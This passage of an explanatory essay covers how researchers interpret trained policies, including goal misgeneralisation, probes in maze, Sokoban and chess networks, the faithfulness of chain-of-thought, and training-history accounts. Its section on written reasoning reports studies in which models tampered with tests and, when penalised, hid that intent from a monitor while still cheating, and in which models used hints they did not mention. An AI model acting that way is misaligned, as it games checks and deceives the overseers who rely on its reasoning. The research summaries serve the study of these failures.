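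Such assumptions are easier to justify for trained policies than for people. We know the reward and the algorithm, so we can reasonably assume that a successful policy plans competently in the situations it trained on, which rules out the account in which the robot hates cans. All the accounts generate the same actions, so the choice between them makes no difference when predicting a policy that is already fully known, but it does matter to someone who plans to improve the agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the environment helps an agent that plans badly, but can make an agent with the wrong goal pursue it more effectively.

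### Recovering a reward from a language model

For a language model trained on human feedback, there is a formula for the reward. Developers typically train such a model to earn a high reward r from a second network that imitates human ratings, minus a penalty, with strength β, for departing from the original model π₀. The policy that does best on this combined objective gives a reply y to a prompt x with probability

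π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so anyone with both models can calculate the difference in reward between two such replies. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the probability of a curt reply from 2% to 1% and raises a polite one's from 1% to 4%. The polite reply's reward is then higher by 0.1 × (log 4 − log 0.5) ≈ 0.21. Direct preference optimisation, a common training method, uses the same formula to train a model without a separate reward network.

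However, the formula produces a reward for almost any two models, even if the second is the first with random changes to its weights. Like the reward of 1 for doing whatever the robot does, this reward restates the policy in another form. It summarises the policy only if a much shorter description, such as "it prefers polite replies", predicts the calculated rewards on new prompts.

Even then, the summary may fail outside training. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, competently answered questions that its developers had not intended it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* discusses the conjecture that goal misgeneralisation might explain this. The conjecture is hard to check without knowing exactly which answers the training rewarded.

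### Testing for goal-directed behaviour

Researchers can also measure whether a policy behaves as if it had a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues used a method by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) that compares two explanations of a path through a grid. In the first, an agent heads for some square but occasionally moves at random. In the second, a "device" follows a fixed table that lists an action for each type of cell it might be facing. A program calculates the path's average probability over all possible target squares for the first explanation, and over all possible tables for the second.

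The method gave a probability of 99.99% that paths to the goal came from an agent, and the same for paths to the goal's former location. It gave 7% for mostly random wandering. It can distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill, at least on these paths, which the researchers scripted. They acknowledge that choosing a sensible range of goals is hard, and that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments.

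Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. They trained 96 of these agents first on one object and then on another. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Training had not determined how the agents should choose. Each agent was tested on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

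Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, so that

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time. If B's score is also 1 higher than C's, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, where guessing would get about half right.

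This is encouraging evidence that a goal-like summary can hold outside training. But the summary consists of 24 numbers per agent, which Brown and Young obtained by observing the agents' choices and which nobody could have worked out from the reward. Agents trained on one object and then another still favoured features of the first, so even a correct description of the latest reward would have been an incomplete summary of their behaviour. Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour did, whereas the maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line usually followed colour. It therefore seems risky to assume that two networks will pick up the same feature.

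### What a general agent has to know

To predict an agent's behaviour from its goal, we also need to know what the agent knows about its environment. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that sufficiently general agents encode a model of their environment when that environment is fully observed. Their result applies to any policy that takes a goal as input and, for a large set of simple goals, comes within a fixed margin of the best possible chance of success. A program can extract the model from the policy's choices.

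As a simplified example, imagine a robot with the can collector's battery that can pursue any goal we give it. We ask it to make 100 searches, each starting on a high battery. It can either signal left and try to end more than k of them with the battery still high, or signal right and try to end k or fewer that way. A competent robot picks whichever goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches from left to right at about k = 60 as we raise k, the probability that a search leaves the battery high must be about 0.6.

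Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and the model. Richens and colleagues derive the model from the policy and the goal.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and agents that act partly at random. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that the original assumption is too strong if it has to hold for every goal, because any suboptimal agent misses the required margin on some complicated goal. It offers a more local guarantee, in which good performance on certain goals certifies the agent's model of one particular transition.

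So a complete description of a general agent can't be much shorter than the environment model it encodes. A one-line goal can adequately summarise the agent only for a reader who already has a similar model. The theorem doesn't cover the CoinRun agent, which had a single fixed task and could apparently do it without representing the coin.

### When a goal is a good summary

A goal is most useful for predicting outcomes when a capable agent acts in familiar situations. Someone who knows that a Go program beats every human player can predict who will win without being able to predict its moves. On levels like those in training, the description "it collects the coin" correctly predicted how the CoinRun agent's successful episodes would end, even though the agent was steering towards something else.

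Individual actions are harder to predict because several may serve the goal equally well, as when a maze has many equally short routes. Anyone predicting actions from a goal also has to work out how to reach it, which may be why even the people who inferred a goal in the coloured grid got a third of the actions wrong. We can't tell from the goal which mistakes a weak agent will make.

An accurate photograph classifier can also be summarised in one line, as giving the label that a person would give. That summary fails for the same reason if the classifier has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them. Knowing the reward is therefore less of an advantage than it first appears. The goal of a capable policy does add a prediction about how a whole episode will end, which can be right even if none of the individual steps could be predicted. Before relying on such a prediction in new situations,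 one should look for anything that always accompanied the reward in training and test the policy with the two separated, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin.

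## Do a network's internals or its written reasoning explain it more faithfully?

Behaviour alone often can't show why a policy acts as it does, as with the agent that ran past the coin, but researchers can look inside the network. In small game-playing networks, they have found plans and goals and changed the agent's behaviour by editing them. A language model's written reasoning is much easier to read, but it can omit what determined the answer. Neither kind of explanation can be assumed to be faithful, but explanations of internals are usually easier to test, at least in small networks.

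### Probes, features and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the calculations inside a network. When a network processes an input, each unit produces a number, its activation. A feature is a property that the activations represent, such as the position of a goal. To find features, researchers look at activations for many inputs or train a probe, a small model that predicts a feature from the activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible value of the feature and predicts the value with the largest sum.

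A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Suppose the can-collecting robot's network has one unit that tracks the battery and another that tracks a warning lamp, which lights up whenever the battery is low. A probe can read "battery low" perfectly from the lamp unit even if the robot's decision depends only on the battery unit.

Researchers therefore also intervene by changing some activations and checking whether the behaviour changes as their explanation predicts. They can set activations to zero (ablation), copy them from another input (activation patching) or push them in a chosen direction (steering). For example, if two activations are (1, 1.5) and a probe has weights (0, 1) for "right" and (1, −1) for "never", the sums are 1.5 and −0.5, so the probe's answer is "right". Adding the weights for "never" to the activations changes them to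 (2, 0.5) and the sums to 0.5 and 1.5, so the probe's answer becomes "never". If the network uses this feature, the agent should stop going right.

### A movable goal in a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network from Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner of the maze.

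They first tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so "it goes to the top right corner" is a poor summary of its behaviour. A formula using three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese.

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels track the cheese. To test this, they replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore mostly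 carry the cheese's position, but also some other information.

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by raising just one of the 32,768 activations, although it sometimes ignored the edit and was harder to steer to distant squares off its usual route. They measured this by the average probability per step of taking the direct route to a target square. In small mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the agent would complete a ten-step route without deviating only 2.6% of the time. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they had not found.

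### Plans in Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied whether an agent given no model of the game and no built-in search procedure had learned to plan. An agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates their consequences and acts on the result.

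The researchers trained a linear probe to predict, for each square of the board, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, or "never". Another probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, but did far better than probes that received the board itself. The predicted directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if the agent uses the time to improve its plan.

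The interventions used levels built with a short route and a long one, and tested whether adding the probes' weights to the network's activations would make the agent take the long route. In the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of cases for the agent's own path and 80.6% for the path of a box. With weights from untrained probes, it worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further with a similar agent and explained how the weights build the plan. They inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that represent future paths. A high activation in a "box right" channel, for example, means that the agent will push a box right from that square. The plan forms in four steps:

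1. The network activates path channels next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Certain weights extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. If two paths for the same box compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues then tried to make the agent choose a different move by editing the channels or by using probes:

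| What they used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Channels for box movement | 86.3% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Channels for agent movement | 53.2% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

They attribute the probes' lower scores to weights on channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect it. The channels for the agent's movement matter only when it isn't pushing a box, but the test included moves when it was pushing one.

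The best evidence for their account is its successful predictions about new situations. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. If the network extends paths a square at a time, strengthening the weights responsible should allow longer paths. When the researchers multiplied those weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level. The account also explains how the agent chooses between routes. It favours whichever path connects to the target first, which is usually the shorter one, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. A description based on the reward would be less accurate, because the penalty of 0.1 points per step might suggest that the agent compares the lengths of routes.

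The explanation is still incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels. Erasing the stored values of the 37 channels outside the path group lowered the share of levels solved by 10.5%, compared with 57.6% for the path channels. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points, but all of these had the same architecture.

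### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network has 109 million parameters and processes each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model processes tokens. It is a policy, but its training resembles supervised learning because it learns to match the moves that a search preferred in earlier games.

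Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not. Each puzzle has a known best line of play, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. The researchers made a small change to each board that altered the best move, then copied activations from the changed board into the network's calculation for the original, one square at a time. In one middle layer, copying the activations of the square where the third move ends reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying those of the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

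A probe could also predict the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this behaviour depends heavily on the position.

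Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the network sometimes doesn't play the moves its look-ahead finds. They used a "logit lens", which calculates the move the network would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, the lens gave the correct move at a middle layer, but the network's final output was wrong. There were still signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, as a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that the network solved.

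The correct move in these puzzles was usually a forcing one, such as a check or a capture, but the network usually chose a quiet move. Sacrifices featured in 87.3% of the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network's last layers favour safe play, so they steered it to give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had solved before.

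The final layer still improves play overall, since removing it lowers the network's playing strength by about 600 rating points. A preference for safety presumably helps in ordinary games and fails in unusual positions. "The network looks ahead" therefore faithfully describes part of its computation, but someone who used it to predict the network's moves would be wrong in thousands of these puzzles. A complete account also needs to explain how the network weighs the result of look-ahead against its other tendencies.

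### Chess concepts for grandmasters

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, represents many concepts that people use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have.

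They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it rejected, and searched for a direction in the activations that scored higher along the preferred line. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another network play such positions and if it seemed absent from human games. They then showed four leading grandmasters positions illustrating each concept. In one, most players would attack the king with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

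After studying the examples, the grandmasters seemed to find AlphaZero's moves more often. This is a demanding test of an explanation, because people had to use it to predict the policy's moves in new positions. But four people are too few to estimate the effect reliably, and few other policies have world-class experts to study them. Schut and colleagues also found it difficult to put the concepts into words without oversimplifying them. The grandmasters may have learned to recognise a pattern without being able to explain why AlphaZero's moves follow it.

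### Why language models are harder to study

These successes depend heavily on features of these games. The rules are known, so researchers can guess which variables a good player needs. In all three games, parts of the network correspond to squares on the board, and a channel in the maze or Sokoban network can be read like a map. Researchers can check a suspected plan by letting the agent carry it out, and in the chess puzzles they know the best line of play in advance.

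A language model drafting a letter has no board, no short list of relevant variables and usually no single correct continuation. Its units often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers try to separate these with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. In their review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that this worked in models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. They also list problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when the autoencoder is retrained from a different starting point. They consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the failures that matter most for safety.

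Taufeeque and colleagues also note that much of the work on language models explains simpler algorithms than the planning of their Sokoban agent. The most extensive study they cite, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, traces how the model handled particular prompts. Such an explanation may not apply to other prompts, whereas an account based on the Sokoban agent's weights applies to every level.

Training on reward probably doesn't explain why the game networks are easier to understand. The small transformers that output the largest of four numbers learned from examples rather than from reward, and researchers understood them well enough to prove bounds on their accuracy. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a small Pac-Man game, but left open whether an arbitrary agent in an arbitrary environment would learn to plan.

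A small network can still be hard to interpret. Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, found that a small ReLU policy used about 950 different linear formulas in 1,000 steps, because the formula depends on which units are active. They designed a network limited to eight formulas, which scored 0.81 on a set of simulated control tasks, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary network. A reader can inspect all eight, but another neural network selects which one to use at each step, and its selection remains unexplained.

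### Several mechanisms can pass the same tests

Even a successful experiment may not identify a unique mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines this objection in networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed, including incompatible ones, and applies the usual tests to them. One such test keeps only the part of the network thought to produce the behaviour and measures how closely that part's outputs match those of the whole network.

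The robot with the warning lamp shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the battery unit and the lamp unit are each 1 when the battery is low and 0 otherwise, and the robot recharges if their sum is at least 1. Keeping either unit alone reproduces every decision, so the explanations "it relies on the battery" and "it relies on the lamp" both pass. Setting just one unit to zero changes no decisions, which wrongly suggests that the unit doesn't matter.

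One response is to require an explanation to pass several tests. Setting both units to zero stops the robot from recharging, which shows that at least one of them matters. Turning on the lamp when the battery is full sends the robot to its charger, which rules out the explanation that it reads only the battery. The remaining explanation, that either signal is enough, is correct. However, a large network has too many combinations of units to test them all.

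Another response is that people may not need a unique explanation if the candidate explanations all predict the same behaviour and the same effects of any edit someone might make. This is less reassuring for safety, where people often worry about unusual situations in which the explanations would make different predictions.

Much of each network also remains unexplained. An incomplete account can still be useful, as in the enlarged Sokoban level, but it can't rule out other mechanisms in the network. Proofs built from a mechanism can measure how much the account leaves out, though so far only for very small networks.

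### Written reasoning as self-description

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In reinforcement learning, the reward often depends only on the final answer, so training favours reasoning that leads to correct answers, whether or not it accurately describes how the model reached them. But the model also uses the written reasoning as input when it produces the answer, so a calculation written over many lines may be the one it actually used.

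We therefore need to know whether the answer depends on the written reasoning and whether the reasoning mentions everything important that influenced the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the first in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the text. They found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks.

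To test whether written reasoning reports what influenced an answer, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. They select the cases where the hint changes the model's answer to B and count how often the reasoning mentions the hint. If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 50 of these cases, the score is 25%. Some of these answers would have changed by chance, so the score needs a correction.

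Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the scores levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages may no longer be typical.

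In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings their written reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. "It picks the hinted answer" would have been a short and accurate summary of these policies, and anyone could have found it by watching the models' choices.

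### When the reasoning is more reliable

Written reasoning can still be informative despite these results. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may have to write out a long calculation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), and found that when hints were complicated to use, the reasoning almost always showed the model using them. Omissions are therefore most likely where an influence takes little computation, as with a bias towards pleasing the user.

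Reasoning can also reveal misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by tampering with the tests. A second model detected the tampering better when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, it continued to cheat but stopped writing about it. A developer who wants to use a model's reasoning as evidence should therefore avoid training the model to make that reasoning look good.

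OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) reports that longer reasoning generally made a model's behaviour easier to detect across a range of tests, and that the ordinary reinforcement learning runs it examined did not make detection substantially harder. But written reasoning can reveal a particular kind of behaviour without faithfully explaining the whole decision. For example, it can show that a model plans to delete a test without showing why the model chose one solution over another.

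Internal evidence could expose some of what written reasoning omits. Sandmann and colleagues cite findings that language models, like the chess network, sometimes have a correct answer in their middle layers that later layers override. In a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, the cause was a tendency to agree with the user. Written reasoning that gives only arguments for the final answer would leave out this conflict, but a probe could detect it and an intervention could test its cause. Someone must suspect a particular influence before testing for it, and for a long task the written reasoning is usually the most practical place to start looking.

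## Why might training history be the most faithful account?

Rules, goals and internal mechanisms all describe a trained network. We could instead describe how it was trained. Its training recipe consists of the code, the architecture, the objective, the source of data or environment, and the settings. Its training history consists of the order of the data, the rewards, and the successive versions of the weights in one particular run. Some researchers argue that people can understand the recipe better than the trained network. Others argue that anyone who ignores the history and looks only at the trained network will misread it. The two arguments face different objections.

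### The argument for learning rules

Lillicrap and Kording made the case for the recipe in 2019. Their argument has three premises:

1. To understand a system, people need a compact description of it.
2. A system that acts skilfully in a complicated world has no compact description, because most of what it knows comes from that world.
3. The code that trains such a system is compact.

They conclude that we should study how networks learn. Writing for neuroscientists, they suggest that neuroscience should likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

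Lillicrap and Kording support the first premise mainly by appeal to experience. Machine learning practitioners feel that they understand a few pages of code, and can use that understanding to build variants for new problems. They accept that people may one day find ways to reason about systems that aren't compact. The premise seems reasonable for a description that someone has to hold in their head, but not for one that a computer will check, such as VIPER's 769-node tree.

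The second premise depends on the task. Lillicrap and Kording accept that people can build good models where the world is simple, and cite the reflex that steadies our eyes when we move our heads. Cart-pole is similar, because its policies fit on one line and can be understood without the training recipe. For harder tasks, they admit that someone may yet invent a language in which people could write a strong Go network without training it. But they doubt that trained networks will be like gases, which we can describe by temperature and pressure without following every atom. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past, whereas each unit of a network may have learned something different. The Sokoban agent is a partial counterexample, because researchers explained, though not completely, how its weights build a plan.

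The third premise was more plausible in 2019 than it is now. Lillicrap and Kording were considering networks whose architecture, loss function, learning rule and optimisation method could each be described in a few equations. A language-model agent goes through several stages of training with many data sources, environments and graders, and its developer may publish few of the details. Lillicrap and Kording also thought that trained weights were of little use beyond the exact task they solved. People now routinely adapt published language models to new tasks, often without access to the original data.

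Even if all three premises hold, they support describing a network by its training recipe only because the recipe is the part that people can understand. Someone who understands the recipe may still be unable to work out what the network will do.

### When the finished network misleads

Naomi Saphra, a language model researcher, argues for studying a network's training history. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, criticises methods that examine only the final state of a network. She compares them to biology before Darwin, when people explained each trait of an animal with a pleasing story about its purpose. Some parts of a network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, having lost a function they served early in training.

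Her main example, in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), is about image classifiers. Some of their units respond strongly to only one class of image, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented such units from developing during training, although it is natural to assume that the classifier needs them. Later work traced the units to an early stage of training.

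The can-collecting robot shows how a finished policy can mislead. Suppose the robot always takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random. All its estimates start at zero, the step size is 0.1 and the battery is low. The robot happens to search first and runs flat, so its estimate for searching on a low battery drops to −0.3. Waiting and recharging never bring a negative reward, so their estimates never fall below zero, and the robot never searches on a low battery again. A reader who finds the −0.3 in the final table might take it for the long-run value of the action, which is 2.35 if the robot otherwise follows the best policy. Only a log of the training run would show that the −0.3 comes from a single unlucky trial.

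Saphra's claim is more modest than Lillicrap and Kording's, and would hold even if every trained network had a compact description. She would still study trained networks, but would repeat each analysis on several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. She also accepts that causal claims still require interventions, and that some claims need no history, just as people knew that eyes see long before they knew how eyes evolved.

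### Three tests of understanding

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, extend this into a programme for the whole field. They object to what they call "fix it in post", in which developers correct a model's faults after training without asking why it developed them. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which left the model's bias unchanged.

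Biderman and colleagues propose three abilities as signs of progress, each harder than the last. The first is predicting a property of a model from its training setup, preferably before training begins. The second is intervening when a run is heading for a bad result. The third is designing a training procedure that reliably produces a property chosen in advance.

Prediction works best for a language model's average loss. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use a published formula for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

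loss = 1.69 + (N / 49.1 million)^−0.339 + (D / 1.49 billion)^−0.285

For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14 ≈ 1.92. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens lowers it to about 1.87. Anyone can calculate these losses without training a model, but the calculation does not predict any particular answer the model will give.

Predicting behaviour is harder. Researchers expected models to memorise text more often if it appeared late in training. Their first experiments showed no effect of order, but later ones with better methods confirmed the prediction. Still, without training a large model, nobody can yet reliably predict which passages it will memorise. Designing a model to behave in a chosen way is harder still. Suppose a developer wants the share of women in an image generator's pictures of each profession to match their actual share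 of that profession. Biderman and colleagues report that matching the share of women in the training data is not enough, and that no known training method achieves the result.

These abilities suggest understanding but don't guarantee it. For example, the formula for the loss is a curve fitted to past runs, and it predicts well without explaining why the loss falls at that rate.

### How short is the recipe?

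The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. One way to output a network's weights is to run its training again. If the computation is fixed in every detail, the code, the data and the random seed (the number that determines all the program's random choices) reproduce the same weights. Therefore

K(weights) ≤ L(code) + L(data) + L(seed) + c

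where L is length in bits and c is a constant that depends on the programming language. This is a case of a general rule that Finzi and colleagues cite, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, with the training program as f and the data and seed as x.

The condition about fixed computation matters because computers round their results. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, (1 + 0.003) + 0.003 gives 1, while 1 + (0.003 + 0.003) gives about 1.008. Two runs that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore diverge. When a run is spread over many machines, the order may depend on which machine finishes first. An exact description would then have to record that order too.

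The bound is useless for many networks because their training data takes up more space than their weights. If a classifier with 100 megabytes of weights learned from 100 gigabytes of photographs, including the photographs makes the recipe a thousand times longer than a file containing the weights.

AlphaZero, however, learned by self-play and used no human games, so the rules of chess and the training program generated all of its data. We can therefore replace L(data) with L(rules), which is tiny. A few pages of code and a seed then determine weights that, as Finzi and colleagues note, take up megabytes.

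The same applies to any policy trained in a simulator, as long as the simulator is short. In CoinRun, the game's code, a level generator, the training program and a seed determine all the levels and every step of play. Many policies differ in this way from networks that learn from photographs or text, but because their environment is artificial, not because they learn from reward. A classifier trained on computer-generated shapes would have an equally short description, while the description of a robot trained in a real office would have to include everything that happened to it there. The description of a language model trained further on reward still has to include the description of the original model.

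### What a large data set contributes

Lillicrap and Kording concede that there is no straightforward way to communicate a large data set. A listener who heard the contents and label of every photograph would still not grasp the whole. They therefore divide the description into compact principles, which people can understand, and data, which people can only point to. This is of little help to someone who wants to predict the network's behaviour, because most of what the network has learned is in the data.

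Finzi and colleagues provide a better one. Much of a data set consists of detail that no network could predict, such as the exact brightness of each pixel, and the trained network doesn't need to contain that detail. They estimate how much it does contain with a method called prequential coding:

1. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks.
2. The sender transmits the first token in a code based on the network's predictions. A token to which the network gave probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits.
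3. Both train their networks on that token, so that the networks stay identical, and continue with the next one.
4. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. Subtracting what the data would have cost under the final network leaves an estimate of the information in the network.

Suppose a model trains on a billion tokens. Encoding each token takes 3.2 bits on average during training, and would take 3.0 bits with the final network. The whole transmission takes 400 megabytes, of which 25 megabytes, or 0.2 bits per token, represents what the network learned. This subtraction is a heuristic, and Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method, in which a student network learns from text that a teacher network generates. The stricter method usually gives figures several times smaller, but tends to rank data sets in a similar order.

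Measured with the stricter method, the learnable structure in web text, chess games and small images was a tiny part of the total information. For the images, more than 99% of the information was unpredictable detail. A network therefore learns much less information than its data set contains, but this can still amount to megabytes, far more than a person could read with understanding.

### Short recipes and long computations

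A short recipe may be useless for prediction if it takes too long to run. Charles Bennett introduced a measure of this called logical depth. Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, imagines a computer running programs typed at random, so that a particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. An object is t deep, with b bits of confidence, if programs that finish within t steps account for less than 2⁻ᵇ of the total probability of producing it. A deep object therefore almost certainly took a long computation to make.

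A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, since its shortest description is roughly the string itself, which a computer can print at once. The second million digits of pi look random, but a short program can calculate them slowly. They may be deep, but nobody has ruled out a short program that calculates them quickly.

We can apply this to a policy trained in a simulator. If its network has 3.5 million 32-bit weights, a program that just prints them is at least 112 million bits long. If the code and seed that produce the weights fit into a million bits, the printing program contributes about 2^−112,000,000 to the total probability, which is negligible beside the training program's 2^−1,000,000. The logical depth of the weights is therefore about the running time of the training, unless some fairly short program produces them faster.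 No general method can rule out such a shortcut, because logical depth is not computable, as *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) points out.

A network's behaviour may be much simpler than its weights. A cart-pole network may take a long time to train, yet a one-line rule can earn the same return. But if the training recipe is the only description available, someone who wants to predict the network's next move has to repeat the whole training and then run the result, which is an exact copy of the network they wanted to understand.

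The length of a recipe is also a poor guide to how hard the result is to describe. Cellular automata, for example, are rows of black and white cells in which a rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify any such rule. Finzi and colleagues trained language-model networks to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. The networks soon predicted rule 15 perfectly and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving with more computation and learned a lot of structure. By analogy, two training recipes of equal length could produce one policy that is easy to describe and another that isn't.

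Finzi and colleagues use the term epiplexity for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can find in data X. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they choose the program P that minimises

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The first term is the program's length, and the second is the length of the data when encoded using the program's predictions. The epiplexity is the length of the chosen program.

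Epiplexity can be much greater than the length of the program that generated the data. In another experiment, networks had to predict the state of rule 54 after 64 steps. Some predicted the final row directly, and others predicted every fourth row up to and including the final one. When the computation budget was small, the direct networks gave the shorter total description. They learned more structure as the budget grew, probably by recognising patterns that move and collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, with a far simpler program, probably because they had enough computation to apply the rule itself.

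People who want to predict a Go policy are limited in the same way as the networks with a small budget. They can't rerun the training, so the best description for them could be a long account of patterns and plans, even though the training recipe is much shorter. This weakens Lillicrap and Kording's case, because a system without a compact description may still have a long one that is more useful than its recipe.

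### Stages of learning

Training history would be more useful if networks developed in regular stages that explained their final structure. The best-known example in language models is the formation of induction heads. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Harry" and raises the probability of the word that followed it, "Potter".

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes how Olsson and colleagues (2022) followed 34 models through training. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. As induction heads formed, the benefit these models got from earlier text when predicting later text rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A gain of 0.4 nats means giving the correct token about 1.5 times the probability, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5.

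The order in which a network's parts develop explains its final structure. An induction head relies on another head, in an earlier layer, that records which token came before each position. That head has to develop first, and a model with one layer has no earlier layer to contain it.

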